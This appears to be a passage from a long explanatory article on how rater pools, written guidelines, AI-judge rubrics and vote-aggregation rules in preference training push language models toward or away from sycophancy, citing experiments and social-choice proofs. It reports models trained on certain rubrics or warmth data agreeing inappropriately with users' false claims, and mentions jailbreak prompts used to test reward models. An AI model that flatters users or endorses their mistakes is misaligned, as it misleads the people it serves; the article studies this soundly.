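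Insecure work now extends beyond low-paid crowdworkers. In the interview *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), a Yale researcher argues that gig-style terms are spreading to doctors and lawyers. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and people who do this work outside their full-time jobs.

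Pay varies widely. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed hourly rates for US residents in law, medicine and finance from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst. These are a job board's figures for advertised rates, so actual earnings may differ. Zhang and colleagues report that raters for the Community Alignment dataset were paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and were told to choose according to their personal opinion.

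There is very little evidence that pay itself changes an assistant's disposition. None of the experiments described above varied raters' pay, trained a model on each set of ratings and then compared the models' warmth or deference. Comparing existing datasets can't isolate the effect of pay, because projects that pay more also tend to hire different people and give them different tasks.

Stress and fatigue might also affect ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that validate the user immediately, mirror the user's emotions and delay practical advice. If strained raters supplied 20% of the ratings and were 15 percentage points more likely to pick the validating answer, as in one of the paper's illustrations, an even split would become 53/47, a score gap of about 0.12.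 Hiring more people under the same conditions wouldn't remove the bias, because the new raters would lean the same way.

Psychological strain from distressing material may lead raters to prefer validating answers, but this hypothesis is untested. Most of the evidence for such strain comes from content moderation, where workers review violent or abusive material, and tired raters might just as easily pick whichever answer is quicker to read. If the hypothesis is right, the preference for validation should grow as a rater sees more distressing material. Testing this would require records of what each rater saw and when, which developers rarely publish.

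## What the instructions tell raters and AI judges to reward

Written instructions affect how much a rater's own taste influences the assistant. A rater who follows a detailed manual may choose a different answer from one who only has to pick a favourite, even if both have the same pay and deadline. Instructions matter even more when an AI judge does the rating, because no person reads the answers.

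### One standard or many opinions

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive instructions, under which everyone applies one written standard, from descriptive instructions, under which people give their own views. A developer who wants an assistant to correct every medical mistake would write prescriptive instructions, while a researcher who wants to know how much warmth people like would write descriptive ones.

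To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but with different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement between two people | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
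| Say whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, using a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement of 73.9% is about what you would see if three of the 20 people dissented on every post, while 93.7% corresponds to fewer than one dissenter per post. The detailed guidelines removed most minority judgments before anyone combined the labels.

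A similar change in preference data would have a large effect on a reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap between two answers is about 1.7 if 17 of 20 raters pick the same one, and about 2.9 if 19 do. The reward model learns the same gap whether the raters agree because they have the same preferences or because they follow the same instructions.

The short definition had almost no effect. People who received it disagreed as much as those who gave their personal views, and there was no systematic difference in which posts divided the two groups. A brief statement of principle seems to leave people relying on their own opinions. The experiment covered only hate speech, so instructions for choosing between an assistant's answers may work better or worse. High agreement shows that people applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines were right.

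Röttger and colleagues see advantages in both approaches. Prescriptive guidelines make the standard visible, so outsiders can criticise it, and disagreement between raters points to an error or an unclear rule. But whoever chooses the standard may overlook minority views if the people who hold them don't help write it. Descriptive instructions preserve those views, but a developer may need dozens or hundreds of raters per item to represent a population, and it is hard to tell a sincere difference of opinion from a mistake. They argue that the worst option is not to choose an aim, because the resulting data neither represent people's views properly nor reflect one standard consistently.

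### What developers have told their raters

In InstructGPT's final evaluation, OpenAI's instructions usually required raters to rank a more truthful and harmless answer above a more helpful one. Raters could put the more helpful answer first only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as therapy, law or medicine. Under these rules, the answer that corrects the antibiotics plan should rank higher even if a rater finds the reassuring one more helpful. The reassuring answer had a better chance of ranking higher under the training instructions, which put helpfulness first.

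The evaluation instructions also covered false premises. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer should say that she didn't, rather than call the matter unclear. OpenAI was still exploring how to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in training too, and worried that a model taught to refuse some requests might start refusing innocuous ones.

For borderline cases, raters had to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. This question is descriptive, though the rest of the document is prescriptive, and it lets raters rely on their own taste when two answers are equally accurate but differ in tone. OpenAI also revised its instructions during the project, so not all the ratings followed the same rules. All 19 raters who answered its survey said the instructions made clear what they had to do, but agreement among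 raters was still far below the 94% in the hate-speech experiment. Ranking whole answers is a harder task, so the two agreement rates aren't directly comparable.

In its 2022 instructions, Anthropic deliberately let crowdworkers largely decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. It hoped that varied data and the crowd's collective judgment would be as valuable as a smaller dataset with more checking. It told workers that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only honest answers, but it didn't expect them to check many facts. Like the short definition of hate speech, this instruction stated a principle without showing people how to apply it. Workers often preferred answers with broken web links, which suggests that the instruction had a limited effect.

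Anthropic used different instructions to collect data on harm. Workers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the *more* harmful of each pair. The conversation continued from that answer. Anthropic came to believe that steering conversations towards harm had made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. It recommended that other developers have raters choose the answer that improves the conversation.

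#### xAI's guidance on politics

Elon Musk's company xAI gave the raters of its chatbot Grok, whom it calls "tutors", much more political guidance, according to Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* (February 2025). The story draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. In a training document, xAI told the tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and listed ten principles, including "do not moralize, preach, or judge".

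The document also contained worked examples, labelled as model answers or violations. According to the document, Grok should answer "a hard yes" when asked whether racism can affect white people, and an answer that described the effects of racism on marginalised groups was a violation. Such examples leave a tutor less room for personal judgment than Anthropic's wording did.

The guidance for Grok's tutors could make the chatbot either more or less deferential. Tutors learned that it shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", which discourages both flattery and correction, and that it shouldn't pretend both sides have merit when they don't, which favours correction. A separate project encouraged openness to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories. If a user believes the moon landing was staged, the answer a tutor prefers may depend on which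 rule the tutor has in mind.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually label items without noting which guideline they relied on. Without that record, a developer who finds that an assistant corrects users too rarely can't tell which rule to rewrite. The paper proposes recording the relevant guidelines with each label.

Instructions can also change who stays in the pool. One worker told Business Insider that the training for xAI's tutors seemed designed to filter out people with left-leaning beliefs. Four workers felt that xAI's methods heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, but another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". xAI didn't respond to a request for comment. These accounts describe what xAI asked of its raters but don't show how much their ratings changed Grok.

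### Published rules for assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents about how their assistants should behave. A developer can turn such a document into instructions for raters, a rubric for an AI judge or example conversations for the model to imitate. The company decides what the document says, sometimes after consulting the public.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the February 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)" and may politely push back if a request conflicts with established principles or the user's best interests. The same version includes defaults that context can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. In the October 2025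 version, OpenAI explains that its broad goals can't settle cases where those goals conflict, and sets out whose instructions the model should follow and when it should refuse.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its assistant, Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Its listed authors include several Claude models. Under the constitution, Claude should be "diplomatically honest" rather than "dishonestly diplomatic", avoid sycophancy, and not give deliberately vague answers to placate people. Anthropic also has narrower guidelines, but explains in *Claude's new constitution* that these should never conflict with the constitution. For instance, a guideline to use a gentle tone in conversations about health couldn't justify false reassurance.

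Both companies therefore reject flattery in principle, but raters still have to interpret that principle. Two raters might agree that Claude should be diplomatically honest, yet disagree about whether "the opening could be stronger" is an honest verdict on a dull first chapter. If raters treat such principles as people treated the short definition of hate speech, they will mostly apply their own standards. Worked examples of acceptable and unacceptable praise would narrow the range of judgments more than another sentence against sycophancy.

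A model also has to learn a written rule through training. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* explains that models learn from a broad range of data rather than being explicitly programmed. OpenAI has since measured how well its models comply with the Model Spec, and its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. In earlier generations, models that reason before answering complied clearly more than models that don't, such as GPT-4o. OpenAI attributes part of the improvement to better alignment, but it also expected some increase because it had changed the Model Spec since training the older models. The overall score covers many rules besides those on sycophancy, so a model could score well and still flatter its users.

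### How an AI judge applies a rubric

An AI judge receives the user's message, the assistant's answer and a rubric, and returns a score. In the experiment that Bhattacharjee and colleagues carried out at Meta, the judge gave each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 5, which they converted into a reward between 0 and 1:

r = (score − 1) / 4

They trained the assistant with a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, in this case eight. Each answer gets a value, called its advantage, that depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

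advantage = (r − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

When answers differ in nothing else, a slight preference in the rubric can influence the assistant's training as much as a strong one. Suppose four of the eight answers to the antibiotics prompt endorse the plan and four correct it. If the rubric slightly favours reassurance and the judge gives the endorsements 4 and the corrections 3, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.5. The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.125, so the advantages are about +1 and −1. If the rubric strongly favours reassurance and the scores are 5 and 2, the rewards are 1 and 0.25. The average is still 0.625 but the standard deviation is 0.375, so the advantages are again about +1 and −1.

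A human pool usually weakens a slight preference because some raters lean the other way, as in the 60/40 split on the antibiotics pair. Meta's experiment had no opposing votes because it used a single judge model, set to minimise randomness in its scores. The person or model that writes the rubric can therefore influence every rating, while one rater in a large pool influences only a few. The choice of judge still matters because no rubric covers everything, and the judge scores the rest according to habits from its own training, some of which may come from earlier human raters.

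### Meta's rubric experiment

Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether a rubric that rewards a pleasant quality such as supportiveness could make an assistant more sycophantic. They started with 3,602 values and groups of values from a catalogue based on real conversations between people and AI models. A language model estimated how likely each was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight, and 2,072 passed this first test.

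The researchers then tested 200 of these values on 20 scenarios. Each scenario paired a sycophantic answer with a more appropriate one, and the model predicted which answer a judge who strongly prioritised the value would prefer. The researchers chose 20 values on different themes, including empathy, courtesy, mentorship and social harmony, from the 50 most closely linked to sycophancy.

Claude Opus wrote the grading rubrics from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric gives the highest marks to answers that "encourage the user, validate their views, and avoid expressing doubt or uncertainty" and penalises those that "challenge the user's position". But pointing out a mistake can also be supportive, as when a teacher corrects a student. The social harmony rubric goes further by rewarding answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually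 wrong".

Each value also had an opposing rubric. The rubric opposing supportiveness rewarded honest criticism and appropriate doubt, and penalised false encouragement. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on each of the 40 rubrics for 1,000 steps. They trained another copy using a judge with neutral instructions. The prompts came from Anthropic's early data and Chatbot Arena, but the training didn't use the human choices in those datasets.

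The copies then answered about 3,300 test messages containing claims, and a separate AI grader checked whether they had agreed when they shouldn't have.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Emphasises the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasises the value's opposite | 36.93% |

For all 20 values, the copy trained to favour the value was more sycophantic than the copy trained to favour its opposite. If rubrics made no difference and each pair were a coin toss, this would happen about once in a million experiments. The average gap was 2.95 percentage points, or about three more inappropriate agreements in every 100 answers. The largest gap, 5.98 points, was for supportiveness. Empathy wasn't among the five values with the largest gaps. Its rubric rewards validation of the user's *feelings*, whereas the supportiveness rubric rewards validation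 of their *views*.

The average gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500. It was still growing when training stopped, so these rubrics could possibly produce a gap larger than 2.95 points.

Comparing each rubric with its opposite may overstate the influence of ordinary rubrics. Compared with neutral instructions, the value rubrics raised inappropriate agreement by about two points, and the opposing rubrics lowered it by about one. Even when the judge was told to reward blunt honesty or independent judgment, the model still agreed inappropriately more than a third of the time. Three AI graders assessing the same answers from the human datasets marked between 30.6% and 42.1% as inappropriate agreement, so the differences between rubrics are more informative than the exact rates.

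#### Twenty values chosen at random

Because the researchers had looked for values likely to cause trouble, they repeated the experiment with 20 random ones. This time the effect went in both directions. Rubrics emphasising self-expression or context-awareness led to more inappropriate agreement than their opposites, while those emphasising realistic expectations, intellectual objectivity, data responsibility or clinical precision led to less.

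The wording of the rubrics helps explain some of these results. The context-awareness rubric rewards answers that fit the user's "evident worldview", while the data responsibility rubric rewards correcting errors even under pressure from the user. Whether AI judges make an assistant sycophantic therefore depends on what the rubric rewards. A developer could check a draft rubric by asking whether an answer that truthfully corrects the user can get full marks.

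The experiment is good evidence that a rubric can change deference even when the raters stay the same. It is weaker evidence about commercial assistants, which are much larger than this model and learn from many signals at once. It also doesn't show that rubrics matter more than raters in general, because the researchers didn't train comparable models on different rater pools.

### Training for warmth

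Some developers want a warm assistant that doesn't flatter. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether warmth reduces reliability. They used a prompt to make existing answers warmer through empathy, caring language, reassurance, encouragement and the informal style of a trusted friend. Under the same prompt, the rewritten answers had to preserve all facts, stay about the same length and leave code and quotations unchanged.

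Models trained to be warm became less reliable and more sycophantic. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026 under a more cautious title, which says such training "can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy". The result is more striking because the training examples were supposed to be rewritten without changing the facts. If that instruction was followed, the models learned a way of talking to people from the new examples, not falsehoods, and still became less accurate.

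One possible explanation is that the prompt went beyond a friendly tone and instructed the rewriting model to acknowledge and validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance. A model trained on many such examples may also start validating users' beliefs. Unlike Meta's supportiveness rubric, which explicitly called for validating users' views, the warmth prompt covered only their feelings, so sycophancy can apparently increase even without an instruction to agree.

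An instruction to prefer the warmer answer could increase sycophancy even if raters reject every factual error they notice. Adding warm corrections to the training data might help, such as a reply that expresses sympathy for a user's cold, says plainly that antibiotics won't shorten it, and suggests rest and fluids. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on warm answers of all kinds and another on a set with many more warm corrections. If the second copy were just as warm but less sycophantic, the sycophancy would come from the choice of examples rather than from warmth itself.

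### Whether instructions can overrule a pool's inclinations

The hate-speech experiment shows that people can set aside their own views when they have detailed guidelines, but they don't do so completely. Röttger and colleagues note that no guidelines cover every case, and that people use their own judgment for the rest. They cite earlier research in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate-speech labels but didn't eliminate it.

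Instructions are also much better at changing what raters reward than what they believe. A rater who thinks antibiotics cure colds can sincerely follow an instruction to choose the more truthful answer and still pick the one that endorses a user's plan to take them. If 30% of raters hold this belief, the endorsement wins 30% of comparisons even when everyone follows the instruction perfectly. A note about antibiotics would fix this item, but a developer can't write one for every misconception. Instructions should therefore work better against flattery, which raters like even though they know it is undeserved, than against mistakes that raters share with the user.

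Asking raters for their own opinions doesn't necessarily produce a dataset that favors sycophancy. Zhang and colleagues told Community Alignment's raters to choose by personal opinion, and that dataset showed the weakest preference for agreement of the three Meta compared. The datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the instructions, but the result makes it hard to argue that only strict rules can prevent agreement bias.

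A better test would vary the pool and the instructions separately. Researchers could find one pool that prefers responses that endorse mistaken claims 70% of the time and another that prefers them 40% of the time. They could then randomly assign half of each pool to follow detailed rules against unwarranted agreement and ask the other half for their own preferences. If the rules brought both pools down to about 10%, the instructions would have outweighed the raters' inclinations. If the figures fell to 45% and 15%, the rules would have helped, but the choice of raters would still matter because the pools would still be 30 points apart.

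Some of the answer pairs should fall outside the examples in the rules. If the rules discuss only factual errors, the researchers could include a pair in which one answer lavishly praises a weak poem. They should then train a copy of the same model on each of the four sets of ratings and test all the copies on new messages, because even if raters apply the rules perfectly to facts, the trained assistant might correct people's chemistry but still flatter their poems.

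## What happens to disagreement when ratings are combined

Raters who follow the same instructions still disagree about some answers, and this disagreement can disappear at two stages. First, the developer may combine several people's ratings of an item into a single label. Then the reward model gives each answer a single score, even if the labels still conflict.

### Five ways to label an answer

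Suppose five raters say how strongly they agree that an answer is toxic, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and choose 1, 1, 1, 4 and 5. Ali and colleagues compared five rules for turning ratings like these into training data. They trained their seven small models on toxicity ratings under each rule, then measured how much the models' toxicity scores changed.

| Rule | What the dataset records in this example | Change in toxicity after training |
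|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 1, 1, 1, 4, 5 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 2 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating (majority vote) | 1 | −0.158 |
| Take one rater at random | Most likely 1, but possibly 4 or 5 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | Nothing | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.084 more than majority voting did, which is more than twice the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

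Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal and that majority voting weakens training by suppressing minority perspectives. Averaging also hides disagreement, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 produce the same label as three ratings of 3, but it did almost as well as keeping every rating.

Majority voting may have done badly because each answer had only about three ratings on a five-point scale. Two raters who disagree always tie, and three can easily choose three different points. The researchers broke ties at random, so in these cases majority voting amounted to picking one rater at random, and the two methods did have similar results. Averaging uses every rating and needs no tie-break.

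The rules also produced very different amounts of data. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 ratings, while averaging, majority voting and random selection each gave one label for each of 1,761 answers. Raters disagreed about 85.3% of answers, so the unanimity rule left about 260. Direct preference optimisation compares two answers, and if each had a 15% chance of passing the filter, both would pass in about 2% of comparisons. The unanimous answers were probably the most obvious cases, which teach a model little about borderline ones.

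Dataset size could explain much of the unanimity rule's poor result, but it can't explain everything, because averaging beat majority voting with the same number of labels. Training on 260 randomly chosen answers with all their ratings would test this. If toxicity again fell by only about 0.04, the problem would be the size of the dataset rather than the loss of minority judgments.

#### Coarser rating scales

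Merging points on a rating scale also discards information. Ali and colleagues converted their five-point ratings into a three-point version and a binary one that left out neutral ratings. Training reduced toxicity by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. If a rater gives one answer a 4 and another a 5, the binary version gives both the same rating, so it no longer shows which one the rater found more toxic.

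Dropping neutral ratings also left less data to train on, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail. Everyone used the five-point scale, so the experiment also doesn't show how people would have answered a yes-or-no question. The paper calls the five-point scale's advantage over three points marginal. Its advantage over two points is much larger, but the reported p-values are almost the same (0.0140 and 0.0141), so one of them is probably a misprint.

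These comparisons covered only toxicity, so they don't show whether a different rule or scale would make an assistant warmer or more deferential.

### Majority voting with larger panels

Majority voting is nevertheless common. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research on voting theory and AI, write that many prominent projects reduce split votes to a single winner and treat the rest as noise. Some datasets leave out divided items altogether. The original release of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 excluded examples with high disagreement, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*. (This is a different team from the one behind Community Alignment.)

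With majority voting, adding raters can make a bias worse. Suppose 60% of a large pool prefer answers that agree with the user, and a randomly chosen panel votes on each item. The table shows how often the panel's majority picks the agreeing answer, and the score gap a reward model would learn under the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Raters per item | Labels that favour agreement | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
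| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 25 | 85% | 1.70 |

The pool's preferences are the same in every row, but a developer who pays for 25 raters per item to represent people better gets a bonus for agreement four times as large as with one rater. Recording vote shares avoids this. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds such labels from four public datasets with several raters per comparison, so a 3–2 split can enter training as 0.6 instead of a plain win.

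### Why the reward model acts like a voting rule

Keeping every vote postpones the problem, because the reward model still has to fit one score per answer to conflicting choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the usual training then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another candidate answer. This is equivalent to Jean-Charles de Borda's 18th-century voting rule, in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate earns points according to its position.

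Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Raising an answer's score reduces the training penalty for the comparisons it won and increases the penalty for those it lost. At the best score, these effects balance, which happens when the answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate:

average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(ry − rz))) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

Here y is an answer, z is each candidate answer it could be compared with, and ry and rz are their scores. The right-hand side is y's Borda count. The left-hand side depends on y only through its score and increases with that score, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

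The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and a developer who draws the answers for each comparison at random from the same set. Under these conditions, Borda's rule can choose a different answer than a majority vote would. Suppose a developer has three answers to the user who wants antibiotics for a cold: one endorses the plan, one corrects it gently and one corrects it curtly. Of 100 raters, 51 rank them, from best to worst, as endorsement, gentle correction, curt correction. The other 49 rank them gentle correction, curt correction, endorsement.

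| Answer | Votes against the endorsement | Votes against the gentle correction | Votes against the curt correction | Borda count | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | – | 51 | 51 | 51% | 2 |
| Gentle correction | 49 | – | 100 | 74.5% | 1 |
| Curt correction | 49 | 0 | – | 24.5% | 0 |

(The Borda counts leave out comparisons of an answer with itself, which doesn't change the order.)

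If the developer keeps every vote, the gentle correction scores highest because nobody ranks it last. If each pair is first reduced to its majority vote, the endorsement ranks first because it beats both other answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that majority labels make the reward model follow a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. In this example, the rule for combining labels determines whether training favours telling the user the truth.

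An answer's score also depends on which other answers are candidates. If the developer removes the curt correction and keeps every vote, the endorsement beats the gentle correction 51 to 49. The gentle correction had led only because it was far more popular than the curt one, which hardly anyone wanted. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and adding more of them can change the scores of other answers even if no rater changes their mind.

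#### Compromise and blandness

Borda's rule favours answers that many people find acceptable over divisive ones. This can protect a minority from an answer it strongly dislikes, but Halpern and colleagues report a classic objection that the rule can reward blandness. A joke that half the raters love and half find grating may lose to a sentence that nobody minds.

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 are worth their number to everyone. The rest are worth twice their number to half the people and nothing to the other half. Option 0.9 is worth more on average than option 0.79 (0.9 versus 0.79), but its Borda count is only about 50%, compared with 89% for option 0.79. The reward model's learned scores closely followed the Borda counts, so it scored the safer option, 0.79, higher.

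The same researchers also used real preference data, in which Anthropic's raters had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness data and 25.1% for the combined model. Combining the ratings produced a compromise that met neither group's standard, and the scores didn't show on which prompts the two standards conflicted.

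### Strength of preference

Borda's rule uses only how often raters choose an answer, so it can miss how much they care. In the earlier antibiotics example, 60 raters prefer the agreeing answer and 40 prefer the correction. Suppose the 60 would each gain only 1 point of satisfaction from getting their preferred answer, because they like reassurance but don't mind a correction. The 40 would each gain 5 points, because they want accurate information and resent false comfort. The agreeing answer wins the vote 60 to 40, but it brings a total gain of 60 points, while the correction would bring 200.

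If the 40 also gained only 1 point each, the total would favour agreement by 60 to 40, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't, in general, reveal which answer satisfies people most on average.

An answer's Borda count is the average of its percentile in each rater's own ranking, so it loses information about how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. If a rater ranks ten answers, the top one gets the same percentile whether the rater loves it or finds it slightly less dull than the rest. In the paper's main example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grant out, which benefits most users a little but greatly harms the students who need the money.

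#### Some information can survive in inconsistent choices

The 60/40 example assumes that raters always choose the answer they prefer. But a rater with a slight preference may choose differently on another day, and then the vote totals partly reflect how strong the preferences are. If each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gain from the preferred answer as the score gap, the 60 would pick the agreeing answer 73% of the time and the 40 would pick the correction more than 99% of the time. The correction would then win 56% of the votes, so the reward model would favour the answer with the larger total gain.

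Votes reflect the difference between weak and strong preferences fairly well, but not the difference between strong and overwhelming ones. If the 40 gained 50 points each instead of 5, their choices would hardly change, because they already pick the correction almost every time.

A developer could ask each rater for more information to learn how strongly the pool disagrees. Halpern and colleagues note that when each rater makes just one comparison, a 50/50 split could mean that nobody cares or that half the pool strongly opposes the other half. They describe research in which, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater or a choice of the best of three answers would be enough to tell such pools apart. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strong the preference is. Some datasets already include ratings of preference strength that training discards, as happened with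 Anthropic's eight-point scale.

Giving strong preferences more weight by adding up gains assumes that one person's 5 points are worth five times another person's 1, which no rating scale can guarantee. Raters who know that strength counts can also exaggerate it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Giving heavy weight to the preferences of a user who is furious at any correction would make the assistant more sycophantic.

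### How far the result can fall short

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much satisfaction can be lost because comparisons don't fully record how strongly people prefer one response to another. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any model could achieve to the average the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users could get, on average, only half the satisfaction that the best possible model would give them.

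They measure each person's satisfaction from 0 to 1 and assume that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in satisfaction multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more consistently people choose what they prefer. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, while someone who sees a difference of 0.1 picks the better one 62% of the time. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

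(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is about 2.5 at β = 5.

In the proof's example, 10% of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 90% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.044. The minority nearly always votes for its favourite, while the majority is almost indifferent and votes against it only slightly more than half the time. The vote on every pair of answers therefore splits evenly. The minority's favourite provides an average satisfaction of 0.10, compared with about 0.04 for each of the others, but a developer can't tell from the votes which answer it is.

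Standard training can do worse than this unavoidable minimum. Gölz and colleagues prove that Borda's rule has a distortion of at least roughly β when β is large, about twice the minimum. With the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. The reward model may then base its scores mostly on comparisons with an answer the assistant can hardly ever write, and misrank the answers the assistant can write. Direct preference optimisation has the same weakness in their analysis. A method that learns from the comparisons without reducing them to one score per answer achieves the minimum.

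These are all worst cases, so they don't show how much satisfaction a typical rater pool loses. Finding that out would require measuring people's satisfaction separately from their votes.

#### Unanimous preferences can lose too

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models against two basic requirements for a voting rule. Pareto optimality means that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the rule must rank the preferred answer higher. Pairwise majority consistency means that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule must choose that ranking. Borda's rule meets the first requirement but not the second. In the example with three antibiotics answers, pairwise majorities rank the endorsement first, the gentle correction second and the curt correction third, but Borda's rule puts the gentle correction first.

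Reward models can fail both requirements because they calculate scores from text features that many answers share, so in practice they can't score every answer independently. Suppose, to simplify, that a reward model can measure only warmth. If raters usually prefer warm answers, it will score a warm answer above a brisk one even when the user's friend is choking and every rater would choose the brisk instructions.

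Real reward models detect far more than warmth. But Ge and colleagues prove that a reward model that scores answers by adding up weighted features can still rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater. This can happen even when a model of the same kind could reproduce each rater's own ranking exactly. Training looks for the one set of weights that best fits all the comparisons, and many comparisons that favor different weights can override a unanimous one. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to more complex models.

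Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both requirements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that works on real preference data and violates the requirements less often than the usual method. Meeting both requirements still wouldn't protect a minority that cares strongly, because pairwise majority consistency depends only on which side has more votes.

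### When disagreement is a mistake

Preserving every minority judgment isn't always desirable, because some raters misread the question, miss a false statement or click the wrong button. Majority voting handles scattered mistakes well, but it makes common ones harder to see. If each of five raters independently has a 70% chance of recognising the correct answer, the majority will be right 84% of the time. That falls to 32% if each has only a 40% chance because most people share a misconception.

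How much this matters depends on how much of the disagreement is error. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets with several raters per pair of answers. Raters favoured different answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone was neutral or had only a slight preference. The researchers read a sample of the divided pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten types. A pair could have several causes, and the table lists the most common types.

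| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes or faulty text in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not rater error. Much of it concerns style, so a majority vote on these pairs would mostly settle matters of taste. The category for mistakes, where the antibiotics pair would belong, covers flaws in the *answers*, which some raters may have missed and others may have considered unimportant.

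The evidence on carelessness is weaker. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text, so if a rater chose at random between a long answer and a short one, it would look like a disagreement about length. Three of the researchers independently labelled 50 pairs from each dataset and reached only moderate agreement on the causes. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that some raters may also have no real preference and produce one because the task requires a choice. These raters haven't made a mistake, but they have no minority judgment to preserve either.

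Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models score pairs of answers in almost the same way whether or not raters agree on which answer is better. For one model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap between the two answers' scores was 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 when each answer had raters who strongly preferred it. Training on every individual rating made models less confident overall, but they still scored pairs that divided raters much like pairs that raters agreed on.

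#### Ways to find the errors

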